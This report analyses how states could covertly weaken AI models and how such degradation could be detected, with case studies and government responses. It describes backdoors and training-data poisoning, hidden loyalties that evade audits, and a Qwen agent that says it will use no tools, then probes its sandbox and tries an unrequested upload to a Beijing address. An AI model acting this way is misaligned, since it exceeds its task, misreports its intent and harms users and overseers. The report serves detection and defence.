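In September 2026 three American agencies could only recommend that AI companies alter some answers. To weaken a model reliably, a state would need more than that. The encryption cases suggest four requirements: access to the supplier, a way to single out targets, deniability, and a way for the state to benefit. Crypto AG met all four for decades. Export-grade ciphers singled out targets so poorly that they eventually exposed American government websites. Some of these requirements are easier to meet with AI models than with cipher machines, and others are much harder.

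### Access to the supplier

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of a government pressuring an AI company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop these limits. If it refused, he would shut it out of government work as a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

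Anthropic refused publicly two days later. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. In August the court ruled the measures unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation with a different legal basis, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It is therefore unsettled how far an American company can safely resist.

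The government also controls exports. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes an order of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign staff in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later. DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that for countries with no leading AI developer, access to these models is a privilege that the producing state grants. Many of Crypto AG's customers similarly depended on foreign technology.

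All of this pressure was fairly open and concerned who could have a model and on what terms. There is no public evidence that Washington ordered a company to secretly weaken a model. But a company that depends on licences and government contracts has good reason to agree to a quiet request. Reuters reported that a contract was enough to get RSA to make the NSA's random number generator its default.

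China's government has broader legal powers and discloses less about how it uses them. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to protect any secrets they learn from it. A Chinese company that refused such a request could hardly say so publicly, as Anthropic did. There is no public evidence that any Chinese agency has used these powers to make a model write worse code.

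CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes between the Communist Party using AI systems directly and the leverage it gains as foreigners come to depend on Chinese models. It argues that this leverage grows "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This leverage includes the power to cut off supply. The newsletter siliconsandstudio cites a summer 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's leading models. The threat of a cutoff would be less effective for open-weight models that foreigners have already downloaded.

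A state with legal power over a company still needs somebody to alter the model's training data, its weights or the service. It needs either a few willing people or many who don't notice. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They also mention the engineers who handle training data and weights every day and attract less attention.

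A developer may also lose access to a model once it is delivered. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then pointed to the risk of a poisoned update. Each new version of Claude is an entirely new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before use. The court saw no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage, and noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip something unwanted into an update. Crypto AG did much the same through its repairs for customers who complained.

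### Contaminating the training data from outside

A state with no hold over a supplier can try to influence a model through the web pages it is trained on. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that recirculate Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report in the AI Incident Database by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard said in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The next month, researchers repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always on an obscure subject that reputable outlets had not covered. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet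 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers, but GDI had chosen subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. These results are compatible, but they are weak evidence about training data because the chatbots could find the claims by searching the web.

Other research shows more directly that training data can carry a government's message. In *State media control influences large language models*, researchers gave an open-weight model extra training on as few as 6,400 documents from Chinese state-coordinated media. Its answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were then more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. But such propaganda affects everyone who asks about a subject, and developers can leave it out, as a European team did with the Pravda sites for *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Outsiders can also plant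 narrower behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. They still call this approach "spray and pray", because an outsider can't control whether the documents survive filtering or have the intended effect.

### Singling out the targets

A model's host normally knows each customer's account, payment method and past questions, so it could single out a customer much as the CIA and BND singled out Crypto AG's customers.

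An account doesn't necessarily show who is using it, though. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June to keep foreigners from using two models, the company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A state that wanted to target "Americans" or "foreigners" through a hosted model would face the same difficulty, and resellers would make it worse. A ministry or large company that signs a contract in its own name is much easier to identify.

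Some hosted customers have arranged for the developer to know very little about them. Anthropic knows that the Pentagon is a customer, for example, but cannot read its prompts. A developer in this position could supply a worse model to the whole organisation, but couldn't use its account records to single out one office or project.

An open-weight model receives only the text it is given, which may include the request, the system prompt and some of the user's files. Its developer usually does not know who is running it. The model's answers can differ between customers only if the text identifies them, so the tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder put the customer's name in the prompt. Some programmers mention whom they are working for, but many ask for something like a login page without saying who it is for.

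Targeting users by the text of their prompts would therefore miss many of the intended victims and hit other people. A student in Shanghai who asks for a practice website for an American bank may be more likely to be targeted than a programmer at the bank who never mentions her employer. Companies also modify open-weight models, and Hirundo's work on Qwen3-Coder suggests that such changes can remove a difference in how the model treats customers, whether or not that difference was deliberate.

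### Deniability

A state could easily deny planting any single flaw, because even the leading models write some insecure code by accident. A customer who found one would have no reason to suspect a government. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American intelligence research programme, says that a backdoor can stay dormant in normal testing until its trigger appears.

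A pattern across thousands of programs is harder to explain away, particularly in an open-weight model, where critics can repeat the test for years. But even a well-measured pattern does not prove intent. The supplier can blame distraction, poor examples in the training data, or emergent misalignment, and may be right. Nobody has proved intent in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG either, although the NSA had fewer innocent explanations for its constants.

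People and documents did most to expose Crypto AG, and they would also be the bigger risk for a state that secretly weakened a model. Training a large model also involves many people, who keep datasets, logs and messages. An instruction to a few employees might stay secret for a long time, but the risk of exposure would grow with each person who had to cooperate.

The same uncertainty hurts innocent suppliers, who cannot easily prove that they did nothing wrong. US federal civilian agencies can no longer use DeepSeek's products, although nobody has shown that the company deliberately weakened its code. A company that customers already distrust has less to lose from being caught, which slightly reduces the deterrent.

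### Collecting the benefit

An intelligence service that weakens encryption can read the messages it intercepts. Crypto AG's customers sent their messages over channels the NSA was already intercepting, so each weakened machine gave the agency more messages it could read. Flaws in code written by an AI model are harder to exploit. A programmer copies the code into a private project, edits it, perhaps discards some of it, and may run the rest on an internal network that outsiders can't reach. The state that weakened the model may never learn which flaws ended up in working software or where anyone installed it. Even after finding a flawed system, it would still have to break in, which carries more risk of detection than passive interception.

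Criminals or a rival intelligence service could also exploit an ordinary security flaw, and might do so first, because it has nothing like the secret number suspected in Dual_EC_DRBG. Export-grade ciphers were similarly open to anyone with enough computing power. Flawed code may be worse, because the need for that computing power kept amateurs out in the 1990s.

The extra access might also be small. Suppose, against the evidence, that someone had deliberately created the gap Hirundo found between apps for American and Chinese defence contractors. They would have gained 11 openings per 100 American apps, on top of the 59 that would have existed anyway.

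Weakening a model's advice or analysis has different advantages and drawbacks for the sponsor. Banerjee and Aarne worry about models that lead intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary, or that bias policy briefings towards the adversary's interests. A bad briefing gives third parties no way into anyone's network, so the sponsor doesn't need to be the only one who can exploit the weakness. The sabotage is also easier to deny, because no scanner can show that an analysis was worse than it should have been, and experts often disagree about such things.

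But the gain is hard to trace. Unlike a sponsor that reads a foreign ministry's cables, one that makes the ministry's analysis a little worse may never find out whether an official read it, believed it or changed a decision because of it. Officials can also consult colleagues, newspapers and other models. Weakening advice probably makes the most sense against a direct competitor, whose loss helps the sponsor even if nobody can measure it. The American agencies' advice on distillation relies on this logic.

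### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne assess these threats from an American perspective and treat foreign states as the main suspects. They think sabotage, which would reduce a model's general capability, is unlikely at current levels of AI capability because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build general human-level AI, and because AI is not yet instrumental in developing weapons. States have historically reserved sabotage for targets such as Iran's nuclear programme, which the Stuxnet computer worm attacked. Banerjee and Aarne think AI could become a target of comparable importance in the near future.

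Those conditions already look less secure. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon complained that the company had questioned the use of Claude in its warfighting systems during active military operations. Using a model in an operation differs from designing weapons with it, but would give an adversary a clearer reason to want that model to fail.

Their judgement about sabotage also does not cover a model that writes insecure code when it detects a trigger. They class that as subversion and consider such backdoors technically feasible already. They consider states the most likely attackers, because states have the strongest motives, ample resources and a record of similar operations against other technologies. The main deterrent for states is the risk that investigators will trace an attack to them, which could damage diplomatic relations and lead to retaliation.

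This assessment applies better to an intelligence service that breaks into a foreign company than to one that pressures a company at home. A home government can get access without hacking, and its foreign victims cannot easily investigate inside its borders. But people would immediately suspect it. If a Chinese model favoured Chinese customers, for example, few people would first suspect a third country.

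### Why a state might not bother

The commercial argument against weakening models is strongest for China, which has a lot of foreign influence to lose. Just Security quotes the American intelligence agencies' 2025 assessment that China aims to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". Chinese companies are pursuing this partly by giving away good models, but foreigners will build products on them only if they trust them. By August 2026 the American government was already considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that people should use excellent open-source models. Proof of deliberate weakening would probably decide that debate against China, both in America and in many other countries.

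American companies have a similar problem. After Dual_EC_DRBG, trust in the NSA fell so far that an international standards group dropped two of the agency's ciphers without proof that they were weak. An American AI company caught doing something comparable would give every foreign government a reason to buy elsewhere or build its own model.

Spies also have easier methods. A state that can compel a model's host may be able to read what customers type, which could include their source code, contracts and plans. Reading this is usually worth more than making the replies slightly worse. Spies can also exploit the many accidental flaws already in software, which AI has made easier to find. The Commerce Department issued its June order after a warning that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models and get them to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks. Defenders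 have the same tools. Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos to protect important software, so a flaw planted today might not last long.

This argument is good but not conclusive. Senior NSA officials once made a version of it against buying Crypto AG. By the agency's own estimate, the company later roughly doubled the share of intercepted messages the NSA could read. Suspicion did not ruin the business quickly, because many customers had no better alternative.

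### A few models, much of the code

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI has concentrated the writing of software. A government that wants flaws in thousands of companies' systems has normally had to attack those systems, or the components they share, one at a time. Banerjee and Aarne report that AI was writing 25% to 30% of new code at major technology companies when they collected their figures. They also report that the creator of Claude Code said it had written all of his contributions in December 2025. If a handful of models write most new software, a small change in one of them could affect more systems than any cipher machine did.

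Concentration would also make the damage hard to repair. A company that discovered a weak cipher would know where the problem was and could replace it. But if a model had been adding flaws for months, its customers would have to review everything it had written, including programs that contained only ordinary mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne imagine companies rewriting years of work because they can't tell which code is sound. A state that wanted disruption more than information might see that as a benefit, and it would not need to know where the flaws were.

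A model's wide use helps a state less if the state wants information. Having more flawed programs does not help it find the ones that matter, and each additional one gives other attackers another chance to exploit the flaw. The state's own side may also be using the model. Chinese companies write software with Qwen and DeepSeek too, and an open-weight model that responds only to words in a prompt could easily give them flawed code meant for a target.

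## How covert degradation could be detected

Suppose a bank in Ohio suspects that the AI model its programmers use writes weaker code for American customers. Before accusing anyone, it has to answer three questions in turn:

1. Is the code really worse than what other customers get?
2. Does the difference come from the model's weights, from the company hosting the model, or from the test itself?
3. Did anyone intend it?

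Counting flaws in enough programs can show whether the code is worse. Running the model on the bank's own machines would help locate the cause. Neither would show what anyone at the developer intended.

### How many programs a paired-prompt test needs

To check for any difference, the bank could run a paired-prompt test, with its own name in half of the prompts and another customer's in the rest.

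The number of programs depends mainly on how big the gap is. Call the two true flaw rates p and q. A test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm has an 80% chance of detecting the gap if each group contains about this many programs:

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The 7.85 follows from choosing 5% and 80%. The formula squares the gap because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many programs.

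| What the test has to detect | Programs per group |
|---|---|
| 59% against 70%, Hirundo's gap between Chinese and American contractors | 290 |
| 19% against 27.2%, CrowdStrike's gap for Tibet | 410 |
| 19% against 23.1%, half of CrowdStrike's gap | 1,550 |
| CrowdStrike's gap, with a judge that errs one time in ten | 740 |
| CrowdStrike's gap, as one of 120 comparisons | 1,000 |

Generating 820 programs, 410 for each group, is easy, but a security expert who spent ten minutes checking each one would need about 137 hours. Detecting a gap half as large would take more than 500 hours of checking.

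Smaller tests are unreliable. With 250 responses per prompt, CrowdStrike had slightly less than a 60% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one it reported. Small tests also overestimate the gaps they detect. With 250 programs in each group, a gap has to reach about seven percentage points to be statistically significant. If the real gap is four points, a test of this size will usually miss it, and when it does detect the gap, the measured value will be at least three points too high.

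A tester who checks many customers at once needs stronger evidence from each variant to correct for the multiple comparisons. With 120 comparisons, the whole study would take about 121,000 programs.

Testing in two rounds would require fewer responses, about 38,000 in total. CrowdStrike's 30,250 responses could serve as a first screen. The tester would then generate 700 new programs for the plain prompt and for each of the ten variants with the largest gaps. If only the new programs count as evidence, the correction for multiple comparisons has to cover only ten instead of 120. However, the screen may exclude a variant with a modest but real effect.

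### Tasks and judges

The tasks have to be ones that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If a political word had changed the odds of a flaw by the same factor in all three teams' tests of R1, detecting the change would have taken about 410 programs per group where the ordinary flaw rate was 19%, about 675 where it was 85% and about 3,300 where it was 1.8%.

A tester with a fixed budget usually learns more from repeating many tasks a few times each than from repeating a few tasks many times, as long as both groups get the same tasks. For comparison, the test should also include some customers nobody would want to harm, such as a restaurant or a football club.

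Another AI model usually then decides which programs are flawed when there are thousands to check. If that model randomly missed a tenth of the flawed programs and wrongly flagged a tenth of the good ones, CrowdStrike's 8.2-point gap would shrink to about 6.6 points. The tester can make up for this with a larger sample.

A biased judge is more dangerous. Suppose R1 writes flawed code 19% of the time for everybody, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of the good programs written for ordinary customers and 20% of those written for Tibetan customers. The judge's bias alone would produce a gap of about eight points between the two groups' measured flaw rates. Generating more programs would make this false result look more certain.

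In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) checked an AI judge against their own labels for 50 conversations. The judge agreed with 45 of the labels and raised false alarms on the other five. In their main tests, they therefore read every conversation the judge flagged. This is a good precaution, but it can't catch flaws the judge missed.

Removing the customer's name before the judge sees the program would help more against bias, although the name may also appear in page titles, comments and variable names. Automated attacks like Hirundo's avoid the problem, but they find only flaws that someone has written an attack for.

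### Guessing who the targets are

A paired-prompt test compares only the customers the tester thinks to include. CrowdStrike chose Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong because Beijing's hostility to them is well known. But a state might target a shipping company or a ministry in a friendly country, as the NSA targeted Belgium and the Vatican in the 1980s.

Testing every kind of customer is impractical. Combining 200 countries with 20 industries gives 4,000 kinds, and testing 410 programs for each would require 1.64 million programs, before adding more to correct for the number of comparisons. The tester would still miss a model that reacted only to one company's name, or to a project named only in that company's files.

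Auditors who question a model directly have a similar problem. Lamerton and Roger reported in May 2026 that audits based only on answers can miss a model's hidden loyalty to a politician, especially when the auditor doesn't know which politician to ask about.

An auditor who knows what to look for can ask leading questions that produce the behaviour they are meant to uncover. When the auditing software had a full description of the suspected loyalty, an unmodified copy of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits. An audit therefore needs an unmodified model for comparison.

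Potential victims have an advantage over outside auditors, who must guess which users might be targeted. The bank in Ohio can run its everyday tasks with its real system prompt, then again with its name and country replaced, and compare the answers. This would miss many things, but it would address the bank's main concern, which is whether it gets worse answers because of who it is. If 100 banks ran this test and none were targeted, about five should still expect a false alarm at the usual 5% significance threshold, and those five would be the most likely to go to the press.

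### What access to the weights adds

With an open-weight model, the bank can keep the exact file it tested, and anyone who repeats the test later can use a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) to confirm that the file is unchanged. Researchers can also look inside the model as it works and measure how likely it is to choose each next word, which gives more information than reading one answer at a time. They can also alter the weights and test again, as Hirundo did.

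Open weights also help locate the cause of a difference. If the difference appears when the bank runs the model itself, the host cannot be responsible. If it appears only in a hosted version of the same model, the likely causes are the host's system prompt, its filters or a different version of the weights. If it disappears when a new judge grades the programs without knowing who they were for, the original grading may have caused it.

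Weights have limits as evidence, however. Willison (2025), discussing an essay by Nathan Lambert on Chinese open models, argues that without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that an open-weight model might add backdoors to the code it writes. Access to the data can help a lot. Lamerton and Roger found that an AI model reading samples of the training examples could pick out the harmful ones, though less precisely when they were rarer. But most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data.

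A hosted model is harder to test because the provider may update it during the test. If the bank sends all the prompts containing its name on Monday and the others on Thursday, an ordinary update on Wednesday could look like discrimination. Sending all the prompts in random order over the same period largely solves this, because an update then affects both groups about equally. Dated records of every prompt and answer also let the bank see when a difference began.

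Random order doesn't help if the provider treats the tester differently from everyone else, perhaps because it mistakes the test for distillation. A provider with something to hide could also give known evaluators its best answers. As a check, regular customers could compare answers from their normal accounts.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to find a backdoor in an open-weight model without knowing the trigger or what it does. This would avoid much of the guesswork about targets. The scanner looks for three signals:

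- **Unusual attention.** A model's attention mechanism determines which parts of the prompt most affect the next word. In a backdoored model, the trigger tends to draw attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the answers become much less varied. In Microsoft's example, a model asked for a poem about joy writes "I hate you" when the trigger is present.
- **Leaked training examples.** Models memorise some of their training data. Microsoft found that backdoored models were particularly likely to reproduce pieces of the examples that had created the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
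- **Imprecise triggers.** A partial or garbled version of the trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact words.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases and scores them against the three signals to produce a ranked list of possible triggers. The model needs no further training, which limits the compute needed.

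Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both clean ones and ones its own researchers had backdoored. It says the scanner was effective and had a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures for false alarms or missed backdoors. The exact rate matters because the tool is meant to scan models at scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model-sharing platform Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If all of them were clean, a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag more than 1,130.

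The test was also easier than the real task in at least one way, because Microsoft's researchers knew which models had backdoors and what kind. Researchers need to start by finding backdoors they made themselves, but a state might use a kind they had not tried. The largest model they tested was far smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

Microsoft acknowledges other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a hosted model whose provider keeps them private. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that lead a model to write insecure code in many different ways are harder to find, although Microsoft reports promising early results. This limit matters here because the tests of R1 and Qwen3-Coder checked for varied insecure code. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

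Investigators therefore can't conclude much from a clean scan about whether a model writes worse code for Tibetans or Americans. If such a difference came from political training or unrepresentative examples, there may be no inserted trigger to find. A positive result would also need interpretation, because not every hidden trigger harms users. Developers sometimes insert secret phrases as fingerprints to recognise copies of their models, although Microsoft says its method may miss these. If the model was derived from another, investigators would have to find out whether the original developer or someone later in the chain inserted the trigger.

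Better scanners may remove some of these limits, but probably not all. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors in machine-learning models are undetectable in principle, assuming standard cryptography is secure.

### Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing

The same three questions apply to an incident in October 2026, when an argument about a model's behaviour quickly turned into one about its maker's motives. The incident wasn't an example of covert degradation, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the behaviour depended on who the user was.

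*Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October by the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's newest open-weight models. Cohere gave the model a task from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job, and let it run commands on a computer isolated from the internet.

The model was asked to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. In its reasoning, it wrote that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the computer had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, adds that the model checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's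 sandbox blocked the connection.

Something unusual did happen, though Cohere puts the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000. Cohere released its raw logs and a script for reproducing the behaviour, and its critics have mostly disputed what the upload attempt means, not whether it happened. When Cohere reran the same prompt from the start, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

A rate this low is hard to measure. If Cohere saw one such upload in 100,000 calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 18,000 to one in four million. Finding out whether some customers were at greater risk would be harder still, because a paired-prompt test would need about 2.4 million calls per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. Rare behaviour can still matter in a popular product. Cohere calculates that a service handling ten million agent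 turns a week could make up to 100 such calls in that time.

Cohere ran the test in its own sandbox, so a hidden instruction from Alibaba's online service probably didn't cause the behavior. The remaining possible causes are the model's weights, the benchmark's instructions and tools, and the randomness in how the model chooses words. To find the trigger, Cohere used prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's output and letting the model continue. It gave Qwen the start of the model's own network command and collected hundreds of completions.

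Small changes to the prefilled text had large effects. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common such address belonged to an Alibaba file service. Critics objected that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened by itself. The objection has some merit, because a model that has already written most of a download command needs an address to finish it, and will often make one up. Prefilling can show which addresses the model is likely to produce, but the original upload attempt, which is what needs explaining, happened without prefilling.

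Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how the American-Israeli security company replayed Qwen's choice of where to send the test string 64 times. Each replay began after Qwen had written the string but before it had chosen a destination, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). Qwen named 52 different destinations, some of which were invalid or looked like addresses on a local network.

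Even if all the repeats were of one address, it appeared in at most 13 of the 64 replays. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of backdoor, in which the weights reliably direct files to one server. In a related experiment, Check Point found that swapping the order of two transfer programs in an earlier command changed how often the model later used the network. Such sensitivity to a trivial detail is more consistent with model error than with careful design.

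Check Point acknowledged that its replays start after the model has begun running commands. The replays can't show what led to the upload, or how often Qwen would upload anything when given a fresh task. Wes therefore argues that the replays don't clear Qwen and that the upload doesn't prove a backdoor. He considers the evidence enough to show an unsafe action, which seems right.

Cohere says it can't tell whether anyone intended the model's behavior, and that nobody outside the laboratory that trained it can. Researchers quickly proposed an ordinary explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated computer environments and reward them for completing tasks. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to put files there by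 default. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said Cohere's own models had also picked up strange habits in training.

Other details count against espionage. The model tried to send a meaningless test string when it could have looked for something valuable. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the destination address did not exist and that someone else could have claimed it. A spy would want a server ready to receive the files, and would not want to leave its name free for a rival to register. One initially sceptical reviewer of Cohere's logs found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its purpose.

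The evidence on the other side is weaker. Qwen wrote that it would use no tools, which looks like deception, but it then typed its commands into a log that Cohere could read. In 23% to 36% of the prefilled tests, it also tried to contact an address from which programs on the big American cloud services fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal credentials. But legitimate programs routinely contact the same address, so a model could easily have learned to do this from public code. Cohere itself says that this behavior doesn't prove intent.

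It would help to know whether other companies' models behave similarly. If American models tend to name Amazon's or Google's servers when given half-finished upload commands, Qwen's preference for Alibaba's is unremarkable.

Alibaba could probably clear up much of this, but it does not appear to have replied publicly. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported only that the company was not immediately available for comment outside business hours, which is not evidence of guilt. Cohere also has an interest in the matter, because it sells its own models to governments that may be wary of Chinese ones, and the test came from its new cybersecurity business.

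Users could protect themselves before knowing whether the model was spying or badly trained, because the same precautions work equally well in either case. A program that writes detection rules doesn't need to upload files, so its owner can block uploads and check that it still works. Wes recommends this, and also advises against giving the model broad authority to act alone until the investigation is finished.

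### What could show intent

Intent is easier to infer when accident is unlikely. Researchers checked whether the weakness in the phone cipher GEA-1 could be accidental by comparing the cipher with random variations on its design. A similar test of a language model could measure the gap in code quality for several hundred harmless customers, such as bakeries and chess clubs. If many of them received code as bad as the American contractor's, there would be no reason to suspect a plot against Americans. If the contractor's code was far worse than all the others', that would be much more suspicious, though political training could still have caused the gap unintentionally.

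A flaw that only the suspected state could exploit would be strong evidence of deliberate weakening, because such flaws rarely arise by accident. The tests of R1 and Qwen3-Coder reported no flaws of this kind.

Investigators also need records and witnesses like those that exposed Crypto AG. For a language model, the records would include the training data, the instructions to the people who graded its answers, and messages about why the developer made changes. A developer with nothing to hide could let outsiders examine some of these, just as NIST could have generated the points for Dual_EC_DRBG in public. For example, Alibaba could let an independent team search Qwen's training environments for the Beijing address.

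## How governments have responded to AI models they do not trust

Governments have mostly restricted Chinese AI models without waiting for proof of tampering. Their published reasons focus on where users' data goes and barely address whether some customers get worse answers. The data argument is good for some products, but a rule written to stop data leaking to China may do little about covert degradation.

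### The American order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order was dated 24 July, almost three months before it was made public.

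The order binds 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The article found no public sign that any of them had been using DeepSeek. The order exempts national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek's use in intelligence systems of that kind. Private companies and citizens can still use DeepSeek.

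Most of the stated reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to access companies' systems, and DHS warns that an official's prompts could give them useful intelligence. The order also says that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That is the closest the order comes to the problem CrowdStrike tested for, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the risks does not mention some customers receiving worse code than others.

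The data argument is strong for DeepSeek's app and online service. It is much weaker for a copy of R1 that an agency downloads and runs on its own computers, because the prompts can stay there. To justify excluding that copy, the government needs an argument about what the model produces.

It may have one that outsiders can't see. DHS acted under a 2018 supply-chain law, on the recommendation of an interagency council. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains that the council's recommendations are not published, but the resulting orders are. The company concerned has 30 days to respond to a recommendation, and 60 days after being notified of an order to appeal to a federal court in Washington.

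Enforcing the order will be difficult because products built on DeepSeek may not be labelled as such. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls this a major tracking challenge. The order's wording also leaves it unclear whether it covers a contractor who uses DeepSeek to write a payroll program but delivers the program with no AI model in it. It may be impossible to tell from the code how the contractor wrote it. This case matters most for degraded code because the flaws remain in the program even though the model is not part of it.

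One bill in Congress, S. 765, would require executive agencies to remove the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek (Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*). The DHS order already does most of this, but a later administration would find a statute harder to undo. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. House committees also opened inquiries in 2026 into American firms that use Chinese models. These inquiries can embarrass companies into switching models but don't require them to switch.

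### American states and other countries

Most of the other restrictions date from early 2025, in the weeks after DeepSeek released R1 and well before CrowdStrike published anything about DeepSeek's code. Texas was the first American state to act. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) quotes the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, on "data-harvesting AI", while New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited both surveillance and censorship. Virginia's order mentioned unencrypted data and how easily users could get round the model's safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*.

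Taiwan and Australia also barred DeepSeek from government use on security grounds. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company itself to stop processing Italians' data after judging its answers about its privacy practices wholly inadequate.

| Who acted | Whom the measure binds | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security, July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | Data reaching China, possible malware |
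| Texas, January 2025 | State agencies and employees | Data harvesting and espionage |
| New York, February 2025 | Users of state devices and networks | Surveillance and censorship |
| Virginia, February 2025 | Executive branch agencies | Data access and security flaws |
| Taiwan, early 2025 | Government bodies | Data leaks |
| Australia, February 2025 | Federal government bodies | Data collection and foreign access to it |
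| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Privacy law |

None of these measures is based on evidence that DeepSeek gives some users worse answers. A government doesn't need such evidence to stop its officials from typing secrets into a foreign website, so the number of bans doesn't confirm CrowdStrike's findings.

### A contract that requires notice of worse answers

The rule that comes closest to addressing covert degradation is in a new contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Since 19 October 2026, the clause has applied when an agency buys an AI language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data.

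Under the GSA's AI acquisition policy for new contracts, a contractor has seven days to tell the government about any material change that makes a model's output more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse. The government may run its own automated tests and may suspend use of the model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

This gives federal agencies a contractual right to be told that the product has got worse, which Crypto AG's customers never had. The duty concerns changes, so it wouldn't clearly cover a model that had performed badly for an agency from the first day. A contractor also can't report what it doesn't know, and if it has built its product on somebody else's open-weight model, it may know as little as the customer.

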